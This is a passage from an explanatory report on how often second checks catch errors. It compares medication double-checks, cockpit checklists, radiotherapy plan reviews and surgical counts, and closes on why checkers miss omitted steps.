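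Westbrook and colleagues then adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. If 71% of doses had an error without a double-check, the rate with one could plausibly be between about 61% and 75%. The study therefore found no benefit from primed checks, but a modest benefit is still possible. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to test their effect.

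The nurses' choices about which doses to double-check could also have hidden a benefit. If they skipped the second check mainly on doses that looked straightforward, the doses they did check were more error-prone to begin with. Adjusting for 13 characteristics corrects for this only as far as those characteristics capture how risky a dose is, and they don't include a nurse's feeling that something looks odd. Nurses who skip a required check may also be less careful in general, which would bias the result the other way, making double-checked doses look safer than the check made them.

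Some errors also happen after the check, such as when a nurse sets the wrong infusion rate, so the check cannot catch them. Counting these errors makes any effect of checking look smaller.

The results were better when double-checking was optional. Hospital policy let nurses decide whether to double-check 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, and they asked a colleague to check 416 of them. Of the double-checked doses, 29% had an error, compared with 37% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for double-checked doses (0.54 to 0.95), and most of the difference came from wrong doses.

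Only seven of the optional checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses used their judgement about when they needed help. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which fits that explanation. But nurses who double-checked were also less likely to be doing two things at once, and calmer conditions may have reduced errors in ways the adjustment did not account for. A trial that randomly assigned which doses were checked could distinguish between these explanations, but it would also remove the nurse's choice, which may be what makes the check useful.

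*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey, summarises an older comparison that found a similar relative difference, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. It amounts to one fewer error in about 1,160 medicines. In the Sydney hospital, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. At that rate, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the error would have been.

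The error rates in Sydney and in the older comparison are so far apart that the studies must have counted errors differently, but the relative differences can still be compared. If the doses in each pair of groups were equally error-prone before checking, the second check removed about 29% of the errors in the older comparison, 22% in the Sydney group where it was optional, and none where policy required it. In the 2026 trial, pairs missed 34% fewer errors than single nurses. All of these figures are far from the one hospitals are usually given.

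### Where the 95% figure comes from

In its 2019 article, ISMP states that independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors. It concludes that a hospital with a 10% error rate could reduce it to 0.5% by introducing these checks.

The 95% figure comes from pharmacies. ISMP cites a 1998 study by Campbell and colleagues in which a second check caught 95% of dispensing errors, lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. It also cites 2001 work in which University of Cincinnati psychologist Anthony Grasha and his colleagues planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Checkers detected 95% of them, regardless of workload or time on shift. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) gives a range of 93% to 97% for such tests. The study often cited for this range does not explain how the checkers did their checks.

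The 95% figure may not always have referred to checks by a second person. An earlier summary of Grasha's research in Pharmacy Times (2002) mentions it when discussing pharmacists who monitor their own work and verify it later. ISMP Canada, the institute's Canadian counterpart, reprinted an article in which Grasha stressed that checks should be independent and that people need training to do them properly. So even if a trained pharmacist can catch 95% of planted errors, a busy nurse at a bedside may not.

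Campbell's figure may also be too high, unless the pharmacy had some way to count the errors that both people missed.

Another result in ISMP's list gives no detection rate, for the same reason. When pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting collection, they found errors in 4.2%, about half of them potentially clinically significant. This shows only that errors get past the first pharmacist and that a later check finds some of them.

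Cina, Gandhi and colleagues (2006) provide a better test of daily pharmacy work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which partly funded the research, reports the results in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*. Over seven months, researchers observed a hospital pharmacy fill 140,755 doses and found errors in 5,075. Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these (79%) during routine verification. The other 1,059 would have left the pharmacy, compared with about 254 if pharmacists had caught 95% of the errors.

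About a quarter of the uncaught errors could have harmed a patient. The researchers judged 70 of these serious and two life-threatening. The true detection rate may be below 79%, since the researchers may have missed some errors too.

The difference matters a great deal in ISMP's calculation. Starting from its error rate of 10%, different detection rates leave very different numbers of errors:

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Errors left |
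|---|---|---|
| 95% | ISMP's upper figure | 0.5% |
| 79% | Pharmacists verifying real doses | 2.1% |
| 66% | One nurse looking for planted errors, 2026 trial | 3.4% |
| 58% | Second-person checks in anaesthesia, from ISMP's list | 4.2% |

The third row uses the rate for one nurse because the planted errors represent the performer's errors, so a single nurse who looks for them is already a second person. ISMP's list also includes a simulation in which the second nurse caught between 15% and 80% of wrong-patient errors, depending on whether the checklist prompted her to verify the patient's identity. So "up to 95%" fairly describes the best result, but the 0.5% was calculated as if that result were typical.

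ISMP gives a good reason to expect lower rates. It expects an independent check to catch most errors that arise in one person's thinking, such as an arithmetic mistake, but a smaller share of errors caused by the surroundings, such as two drugs in nearly identical packaging.

### The dispute over double-checking policy

Researchers and safety organisations draw opposite policy conclusions from much the same evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), the systematic review on which Pfeiffer commented, covered 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. None of the studies measured whether double-checking changed the amount of harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks.

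ISMP replied within two months in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepted that most of the studies were weak, but argued that weak studies are a poor reason to give up a safeguard. Six of the 13 studies had measured only whether nurses did the checks. Several of the others were too small to detect a benefit or relied on reported errors. Very few had tested ISMP's recommendation to reserve independent checks for a small number of especially dangerous drugs and tasks.

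The Sydney hospital's policy required double-checks for 69% of the observed doses, and more checks leave less time for each. ISMP advises against double-checking every high-risk drug or every medicine for a child. So even if routine primed checks failed in Sydney, a few carefully chosen independent checks might still catch errors.

ISMP's account of the results is less convincing. It says that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with double-checking. Chance alone would produce this only once in 128 times if each study were equally likely to come out either way, but a shared flaw is a bigger worry in studies this weak. For example, if more careful nurses double-check more often, several studies could find fewer errors even if the check itself had no effect. Westbrook and colleagues count three of the seven studies as showing no evidence of an effect. Both descriptions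 can be true if those three studies found reductions too small to distinguish from chance.

The two sides also disagree about the best studies. Of the three that Koyama and colleagues rated as good, one found a significant reduction in errors, one found no association and one measured only adherence. ISMP says the two that measured effectiveness both favoured double-checking. One was the trial by Douglass and colleagues. The other followed 32 nurses giving 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, where the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.44 times the odds without one. ISMP describes the checks in both studies as independent, but Westbrook and colleagues say the Finnish study never defined double-checking.

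ISMP also disagrees that the evidence shows double-checking to be ineffective, but Koyama and colleagues did not conclude that. They said only that there was too little evidence to tell.

In a 2026 article, Westbrook, who also co-wrote the review, argues that large studies have confirmed that double-checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit, and that hospitals should stop requiring it. The Sydney study supports this for required checks, though with a wide margin of error, but optional checks in the same hospital were associated with fewer errors. Her trial also found that experienced nurses caught many more errors with an independent second check. She answers that such checks are impractical, and reports that nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said they could not do them on a busy ward. The Sydney study supports her on this, since policy there required 3,563 checks and nurses did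 only 36 of them independently.

Westbrook's other main evidence is a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of hospital stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is reassuring about large harms, but a few extra medication errors would hardly affect deaths or length of stay, which depend on many other things. Westbrook also does not say how the unit counted errors. If it relied on staff reports, fewer checks could also have led to fewer reports.

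The main drawback of double-checking is the nursing time it takes. Westbrook and colleagues estimated from the 6.4-minute average that second checks used about 133 nursing hours a day at the Sydney hospital, or A$2.7 million a year. This excluded time spent looking for a colleague. In her 2026 article, Westbrook estimates about 300 hours a day for one children's hospital, assuming over 3,000 doses a day rather than the 1,800 in the earlier estimate. This time is taken from other care, and searching for a second nurse can delay urgent medicines.

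Hospitals in two countries are now preparing to reduce double-checking. Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* describes an Australian programme, led by Westbrook and supported by a $5 million grant, that will replace double-checking with a strengthened single check in ten hospitals. The university states that the change is safe for children, but the existing studies don't support that much certainty.

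*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long British study in six clinical services across three hospital trusts, where single-checking will become the default. Newly qualified and temporary nurses will be able to ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation, while still preparing and checking the medicine themselves. This keeps the kind of help that nurses chose for themselves in Sydney. It may also avoid the drop in detection among early-career nurses in the 2026 trial, because no one else will repeat the whole check.

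Observers will record medication errors before and after the change, so the project will not have to rely on incident reports. But the study has no comparison wards and is meant to test whether the new arrangement and the measurements are practical. Fylan and colleagues plan to follow it with a randomised trial, which could show whether removing the second nurse leads to more errors reaching patients.

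## How well do checks work on long checklists, treatment plans and counts?

A nurse checking a dose verifies a few details, but pilots of one airliner type work through ten checklists with 80 items on every flight, and planning a course of radiotherapy takes around 100 steps. In studies of work on this scale, people caught from 18% of errors (on airline flights) to 77% (in surgical counts). Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error and how they learned about it.

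### Airline cockpits

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. For most routine checklists, a pilot first sets the controls in a fixed order. The monitoring pilot then reads out each item, the flying pilot looks at the control and answers, and the monitoring pilot looks at it too.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how well checklists and monitoring work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat and noted every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight. Someone corrected 161 of them, or 18%.

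The other pilot made 63% of the corrections, and the pilot who had deviated made 17%. The rest came mainly from air traffic controllers and from Berman, who was technically a crew member and had to raise serious safety concerns. The other pilot corrected only about 11% of all deviations.

The share corrected depended heavily on the type of deviation:

| Deviation | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
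| Error in using the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 78% |
| Checklist never started | 13 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 76% |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 52% |
| Pilot answered a checklist item without looking | 43 | 16% |
| Checklist item omitted, incomplete or incorrect | 42 | 14% |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 6% |
| Required verification omitted | 113 | 1% |

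Crews usually noticed when they had forgotten a whole checklist, but rarely corrected a fault within one. Some of those faults were trivial, such as answering "set" when the procedure called for a number. Overall, someone corrected 35% of the deviations in operating the aircraft, but fewer than 9% of those in checklists and monitoring. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots correct deviations that have obvious effects or seem dangerous. An omitted verification usually has no immediate effect.

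The 18% figure includes only deviations that were corrected, so pilots may have noticed others and let them pass. Captains who were monitoring corrected 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers, who are junior to captains, corrected 12.1%. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been reluctant to challenge a captain, and an observer in the spare seat cannot tell which.

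On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 44 of the 518 deviations left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed. The most common deviation was a late or missing call of "one thousand feet to go" before levelling off. Crews failed to make this call properly about a third of the time, but the autopilot levelled the aircraft anyway.

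Studies that count fewer trivial deviations find that crews catch a higher share of errors. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1999 study by Klinect and colleagues, in which airline crews caught 36% of their errors on observed flights, and a 2006 simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli, in which crews detected and managed 63%. Dismukes and Berman's own figure for errors in operating the aircraft is almost the same as the 36%. All their figures depend on a single observer, who was sometimes too busy writing to see everything and could tell where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads.

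An error can also pass several checks in a row. In August 2005 the pressurisation system of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 was on its manual setting, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed this in their preflight procedure and in the checklists before engine start and after takeoff. They then mistook the cabin-pressure alarm for a different warning and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. If each check independently missed 30% of such errors, only about 2.7% would get past all three. But pilots who have found a switch in the same position on hundreds of flights may see what they expect each time they look, so later checks may catch little that the first one missed.

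Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Accident investigations like these show that the failure recurs, but not how often it happens.

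### The Bedford accident

A crew can also fall into the habit of skipping a check. On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had two chances to find that the flight controls were locked before they taxied. One checklist included releasing the lock, and the next included checking that the controls moved freely. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of either checklist, or of the other three that the crew should have completed before takeoff.

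The pilots had skipped or only partly completed the control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in the aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the checks takeoff by takeoff. The pilots did at least part of the check before seven of the first ten takeoffs on record, but before only six of the last 129, which include the crash takeoff. The NTSB describes this as procedural drift. When a check never finds anything, a crew may come to think it unimportant and start to skip it, until skipping it becomes accepted practice.

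Both pilots drifted from procedures together, so having a second pilot did not stop the drift. They flew the same aircraft almost exclusively with each other, and neither had flown with a substitute pilot for more than a year. The second-in-command was also the company's chief pilot, responsible for making sure crews followed procedures. An outside auditor had passed the company in 2012 without watching a flight.

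The second pilot did not help during the takeoff either. The captain said more than once that the lock was on, but the second pilot never answered him. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft could still have stopped on the paved surface if the crew had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of the captain's first remark.

The NTSB argues that large airlines are better protected because they keep pairing pilots with new colleagues, who can only work together if both follow the standard procedures. However, Dismukes and Berman recorded 22.4 deviations per flight when two pilots were flying together for the first time, against 14.2 for other crews, although only eight flights had a new pairing. Both observations could be right, since strangers may coordinate badly and long-standing partners may pick up each other's bad habits.

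After the accident, the NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common incomplete control checks were. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) uses recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.6% of flights and no valid check before 2.0%.

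The accident had little lasting effect on these figures. The share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.8% before the accident to about 1.5% after it, but had risen to 2.0% by the end of 2015. The share with partial checks did not change significantly. Only about 1% of operators, not including the Bedford operator, had a flight-data monitoring programme, and those that did were probably more careful than average, so the true rates across business aviation may well be higher.

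Crews who forget to release the gust lock have a 98% chance of doing some kind of control check only if they are as likely as other crews to do one. At Bedford, the same habits led to both omissions. This is the covariance from the mathematics of paired checks. When errors and skipped checks occur on the same flights, the average rate of skipping understates the danger.

Deliberate shortcuts are also common at airlines. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, 49% of which had at least one instance of intentional noncompliance. A Flight Safety Foundation article on the archive of these observations reports that flights with more intentional noncompliance also had more mismanaged errors, though they faced about the same number of outside threats. Shortcuts may cause errors, or less careful crews may be prone to both.

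### Radiotherapy plans

Before a patient's first radiotherapy session, a medical physicist reviews the treatment plan. The physicist works separately from the planner but starts from the planner's result, so the review is not strictly independent. The review is also long, and the physicist has to move between several computer systems and compare many settings by hand. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites an estimate that a patient's treatment takes about 270 steps from first consultation to delivery, around 100 of them in planning.

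Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Pretreatment Physics Plan Review for Detecting Errors in Radiation Therapy*, examined three years of reports of potentially serious near misses at one institution. They judged that a physicist's review had caught or could have caught 180 of the 356 errors that arose before the review stage. Of those 180 errors, 125 went through a review, and physicists caught 47 of the 125 (38%).

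Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed this with a planted-error study, *Utilizing Simulated Errors in Radiotherapy Plans to Quantify the Effectiveness of the Physics Plan Review*. They chose errors from incident reports, put them into six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review the charts as usual. The physicists caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). They nearly always noticed when the planned dose differed from the prescribed one, but none noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan.

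The near-miss figure could be wrong in either direction. The reports omit errors that nobody noticed, which makes the review look more effective than it is. They may also omit errors that a physicist found and had fixed, which would make the review look less effective. Physicists find errors often. In *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*, some of the physicists in one clinic recorded 184 errors on 44 days of plan review, about four a day. The planted-error study avoids both problems, but its reviewers knew they were being tested.

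The same clinic had just introduced software to check plans before they reached the physicist. Afterwards, physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose and over 70% fewer involving bolus, material that changes how much radiation reaches the skin, but about as many errors per day in total. Other errors may have become more common, or the physicists may have caught more of them because they had more attention to spare. There is no way to tell which without also knowing how many errors they missed.

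Some errors escape because the review is not designed to find them. According to *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, which cites earlier research, a physicist's chart check would be only 60% effective even if performed perfectly. If the physicist then caught 67% of the errors the check could detect, the review would catch about 40% of all errors and miss about 60%. It could still be the step in planning most likely to catch an error before it affects the patient, a view cited in *Development and validation of a checklist*.

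The limits of review matter more when planning is automated, because software given the wrong prescription can produce a technically sound plan for the wrong treatment. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used automated software to plan prostate treatments for 20 patients and gave five of the plans a wrong prescription or a non-standard safety margin around the target. Five physicists reviewed the plans independently, without seeing the original request forms. The study provides evidence about people checking a machine's work, although the planted errors represented mistakes by the person using the machine. There were only 25 chances to catch an error, so each one changes the detection rate by four percentage points. The reviewers may also have been more alert than they would be in a clinic, because a quarter of the plans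 contained errors.

### Surgical counts

In an operating theatre, two staff count the sponges, needles and instruments together before the operation and again before the surgeon finishes closing the wound. If the totals differ, either someone has miscounted or an item is missing. This is not an independent check, because the two people count together, but the first count gives them a definite number to compare with the last.

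Gawande, Studdert and colleagues (2003), in *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery*, studied 54 patients who had a surgical item left inside them after an operation. The cases came from claims and incident reports held by a large malpractice insurer in Massachusetts. Staff had recorded the count as correct in 88% of the cases where they did one.

When a count shows that a sponge is missing, staff usually find and remove it, so no claim follows. Insurance records therefore contain mostly cases in which the count failed, and the 88% figure does not show how often counts miss lost items.

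*Managing the Prevention of Retained Surgical Instruments* (Egorova, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2008) covered 153,263 operations, of which about one in 7,000 involved a retained item. The final count revealed a discrepancy in 77% of those cases and prevented the item from staying in the patient in 54% of them.

Out of every 100 items, the count would flag 77 and miss 23. Staff would remove 54 of the flagged items in time, leaving 46 in patients. So although the count misses 23% of all items, 50% of those left in patients would have a count recorded as correct. The 50% figure could easily be higher in a set of insurance claims. The 77% is uncertain because one in 7,000 amounts to only about 22 cases. The true rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to about 90%.

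Staff in the same study also reported 1,062 count discrepancies, of which fewer than 2% involved an item left in a patient. A discrepancy can still be useful when nothing has been left in a patient. Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues observed 148 operations for *The Frequency and Significance of Discrepancies in the Surgical Count* (2008) and saw a discrepancy in about one in eight. Most of these discrepancies revealed a misplaced item, though usually not inside the patient.

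### Nuclear and chemical plants

The nuclear industry has written more about independent verification than any other, but has published little that would give a detection rate. Watson and Sides worked on a safety review for a British nuclear licensee, where operating experience linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. They found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Checkers gave little thought to what the performer had done, expected someone else to spot any errors and were reluctant to question a senior colleague. Operators also began to take independent verification, a separate kind of check, less seriously.

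These findings help explain how a check can become less effective over time, but they do not show how many errors it still catches. If a site checks nearly every important action, nearly every important error that gets through will involve a failed check, however good the checks are. The American valve events of 1983 and 1984 have the same limitation.

In chemical plants, operators load drums of different materials into a reactor, and the wrong drum can start a dangerous reaction. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, quotes a 2005 paper by Henderson and Cross on the main weakness of checks in this work, which is that people tend to check only some of the items when there are several. A signature for the whole batch would look the same whether the checker had examined every drum or only the first few.

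The consultancy also summarises a 2023 systematic review by McMullan and colleagues of two-person checking outside healthcare. They found only nine quantitative studies and no evidence that two people detected more errors than one. In three studies of simulated chemical manufacturing, pairs cross-checked automated systems less than people working alone and detected fewer of the systems' failures. Checking a machine may differ from checking a colleague, however. Most of the studies in the review were small and used university students. The consultancy used an AI system to summarise research for the article and had to remove an invented reference from an earlier version, so the details deserve some caution.

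### Comparing the fields

| Work studied | Errors counted | Share caught | How the researchers knew of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flights, all deviations | 899 | 18% | An observer recorded them |
| Airline flights, operating the aircraft only | 314 | 35% | An observer recorded them |
| Radiotherapy near misses | 125 | 38% | Staff reported them |
| Planted radiotherapy errors | 113 chances to catch one | 67% | Researchers planted them |
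| Final surgical counts | About 22 | 77% | Staff found the item, then or later |

An average of these percentages would be meaningless, because each has a different denominator. Even within a single study, the choice of denominator can change the result about threefold. In the radiotherapy near misses, the physicists caught 47 errors, which is 38% of the detectable errors that reached them, 26% of all detectable errors and 13% of all errors that arose before the review. A hospital deciding whether to retrain its physicists would want the 38% figure, while a patient would care more about the 13% figure.

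The figures also measure different outcomes: corrections in the cockpit, errors that a reviewer noticed in the radiotherapy trial, and mismatched totals in surgical counts, whether or not anyone then found the item. Pilots also check each other while flying the aircraft, whereas a physicist can sit down to review a finished plan. A higher percentage for surgical counts is therefore not evidence that theatre staff check better than pilots.

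Within each field, checkers tend to catch a high share of errors when they have something definite to compare the work with, such as a prescribed dose, the starting sponge count or an instruction from air traffic control. They catch a low share when the work looks normal despite the error, as it does after a skipped verification or when a sound plan uses the wrong scan. No single study tested this comparison across fields, so it is an inference, but it agrees with the sepsis simulation described earlier, in which nurses found a wrong label far more often than a wrong calculation.

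### Does length itself make checks worse?

No study appears to have varied the length of a procedure, kept everything else the same and measured the share of errors that checkers catch. Comparing short and long procedures from different fields cannot isolate the effect of length, because checking a medication and checking a treatment plan differ in many other ways.

The closest evidence is a table by Dismukes and Berman that lists the number of checklist items and checklist deviations in each phase of flight. They count each item that one pilot reads out and each response to it separately, for a total of 197 per flight. The last column below gives the number of deviations per item per flight, averaged over the 60 flights.

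| Phase of flight | Items and responses | Deviations on 60 flights | Deviations per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taxiing | 80 | 83 | 1.7 |
| Taxiing out | 22 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Climb | 9 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Descent | 19 | 33 | 2.9 |
| Approach | 22 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Taxiing in | 22 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Parking | 23 | 11 | 0.8 |

Pilots made about as many deviations per item in the longest phase, which had 80 items, as in the shortest, which had nine. Of the three phases with 22 items, the approach had five times as many deviations as taxiing in. More items meant more opportunities for error, but the rate per item seems to have depended more on what else the pilots were doing than on the number of items. Longer flights did not have more deviations.

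This is weak evidence about length. The item counts come from one aircraft type at one airline, while the deviations come from all the flights, so the rates are only rough. The 80 items before taxiing were also spread over three checklists. Above all, the table shows how often pilots carried out a checklist incorrectly, but a crew could follow every step and still fail to see a switch in the wrong position.

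Crews that made more checklist deviations before takeoff tended to make more afterwards (correlation 0.54). Errors in a long procedure may therefore cluster when less careful crews carry it out, and in a cockpit those same crews also check for the errors.

The earlier calculations for procedures of 50, 200 and 1,000 steps assumed that the detection rate stays the same at every length. None of this evidence confirms or refutes that assumption. A direct test could plant the same five errors in short and long versions of one procedure and randomly assign checkers to the versions. But errors would be rarer in the long version, and rarity may itself lower detection. A second long version could have more errors, in proportion to its length, which would keep them as common as in the short version but give checkers more to find. A trial with all three versions could separate the effect of length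 from the effect of rarity.

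## Why do checkers miss steps that were left out?

A checker can compare a wrong entry with the right one, but a missing step often leaves nothing to look at, so the checker has to know the step belongs there and look for it. The ten steps below are an invented procedure for changing the filter on an emergency cooling pump, which normally stands ready to start automatically.

1. Switch the pump from automatic to manual control.
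2. Close the inlet valve.
3. Close the outlet valve.
4. Open the drain valve and empty the casing.
5. Replace the filter.
6. Close the drain valve.
7. Open the inlet valve.
8. Open the outlet valve to the 60% mark.
9. Run the pump for five minutes, record the pressure and stop it.
10. Switch the pump back to automatic control.

Suppose the performer opens the outlet valve to 80% and writes that down. A checker who reads the record will see that it doesn't match the 60% in the procedure. Now suppose the performer sets the valve correctly but forgets step 10, which is to set the pump's control switch to automatic. The new filter is in place, and the pump has just run at normal pressure. The pump won't start by itself in an emergency, but the checker will discover this only if she thinks to look at the switch and knows which position it should be in.

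A made-up example shows how much remembering the steps matters. Suppose a checker working from memory thinks of 70% of the required steps, looks for evidence of 90% of those, and reads the evidence correctly 95% of the time. She would catch about 60% of omissions. At the same rates, she would catch about 86% of wrong settings in plain view, because she wouldn't have to recall them first. Reading the evidence perfectly would raise her catch rate for omissions only to 63%, while a written list that reminded her of every step would raise it to 86%.

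Checkers miss omitted steps because omissions often leave no cue, though some do, such as a blank line on a form or a spare bolt on the bench. Wrong actions that leave no cue are also hard to catch. In the radiotherapy trial with planted errors, for example, no physicist noticed when a plan used the wrong scan.

### Noticing that a list is incomplete

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes, to work out how a system could go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram lacks whole branches. The figures here come from a later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

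One group of students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

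People who allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated one version with professional mechanics.

| Group | Missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | Expected with branches missing | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
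| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share in one version and 28% in the other. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were left out.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41%, so they still failed to account for more than half of what was missing. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, although the groups of 13 and 16 mechanics were too small to establish how much experience helps. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also judged the car less likely to fail at all.

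These results have several possible explanations. People may not think of causes they cannot see, or they may be unsure where a cause belongs. The full tree, for instance, lists cold weather under both the battery and the engine. People may also trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) separated these explanations experimentally. It found that failure to think of the missing causes had a broad effect, that ambiguous categories added to it, and that trust in the tree's designer explained none of it.

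Nobody in the car experiment had to find a missing branch, so the results do not give a detection rate for omissions. Applying them to checkers is an inference. The results do suggest that a general warning that a list may be incomplete is not enough to make people allow for missing items.

People also overestimate how complete their own lists are. *Risk perception and precautionary intent for common consumer products* (Martin, 1989) describes experiments in which Brems asked people to list the ways consumer products cause accidents. Participants thought they had covered 80% of the possibilities but had covered only 40%. When Brems showed them a full list compiled from other people's answers, they more often said they had failed to recall an accident than that they had never known of it.

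Similarly, a checker who knows that the pump belongs on automatic may recognise the step on a list but not think of it without one. This would fit the simulation in which nurses caught far more wrong-patient errors when the checklist included a step to verify identity.

In another of Brems's experiments, people drew their own fault trees before estimating how many accidents each product caused. The trees made them more confident but no more accurate. A checker who writes her own list may therefore gain confidence without noticing which steps are missing from it.

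### Learning from something that is absent

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, a related weakness known as the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that were identical except that one had an extra mark. When the marked display signalled food, the birds learned to peck at it and leave the plain one alone. When the plain display signalled food, they tended to go on pecking at both. Newman, Wolff and Hearst later found the effect in adults, who worked out the rule for telling correct displays from incorrect ones much more easily when the correct displays had the distinguishing feature than when the incorrect ones did.

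Subjects in these experiments had to discover the rule, whereas a checker with a written procedure already has it. The effect is therefore more relevant to what checkers learn on the job. A checker who has seen many wrong doses and wrong labels may become good at recognizing errors, but she has less to learn from when a step is missing. Language models have shown a similar weakness in noticing deleted text.

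### The steps people leave out

The psychologist James Reason argued that analysts can predict which steps people are likely to omit. A person can leave a step out of the plan, forget the intention to do it, drop it while carrying out the task, or fail to notice its absence when looking back. The risk is higher for steps that have no visible cue or that come near the end of a task, after its main goal has been met, or after an interruption.

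Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, tested this approach on photocopying. He asked 95 people to rate 15 possible omissions, and the most common was the one he had predicted, leaving the last original in the machine. The person already has the copies, the lid hides the original, and there is no other page to put in its place. The ratings support the analysis, but they cover a familiar office task and don't show how often people omit steps in safety-critical work.

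Records from nuclear plants give some support. When Jens Rasmussen reviewed 200 incident reports in 1980, about a third involved someone leaving out a functionally isolated step, one that nothing in the surrounding work reminds people to do. Switching the pump back to automatic is such a step.

Maintenance has many steps that are easy to leave out, because it often involves undoing something temporary after the repair is finished. A mechanic cannot take off a cover without removing its bolts but can put it back with one missing. At Indian Point, staff closed the spray valves during a shutdown and nobody reopened them. On the Helios aircraft, the pressurisation switch apparently stayed on manual after maintenance. Both cases fit Reason's account, although two cases chosen after the event cannot test it.

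*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) analysed 245 incidents that airline crews had reported to a confidential American database. Interruptions by flight attendants and others contributed to 20 lapses, in which a pilot forgets an intended action, but to no slips. Inattention of some kind played a part in 87% of errors of omission and 54% of errors of commission.

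Several of these conditions would also affect a checker, who arrives after the main goal has been met, sees a pump that has just run normally and has nothing to remind her of the switch. Checkers may therefore be most likely to overlook the same steps that performers most often omit, and more errors would then go uncaught than we would expect from the average error and miss rates. This is an inference, since Reason's analysis concerns performers.

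A phone call that makes the performer forget step 10 doesn't affect a checker who comes an hour later. A separate check should therefore work well if interruptions cause most omissions, but less well if people mainly miss steps that are easy for anyone to forget.

### Three ways for a step to go missing

When a pump fails to start because its switch is on manual, the performer may have skipped a step, the procedure may have lacked that step, or the checker may have skipped part of the check. Testing each possibility requires a different comparison.

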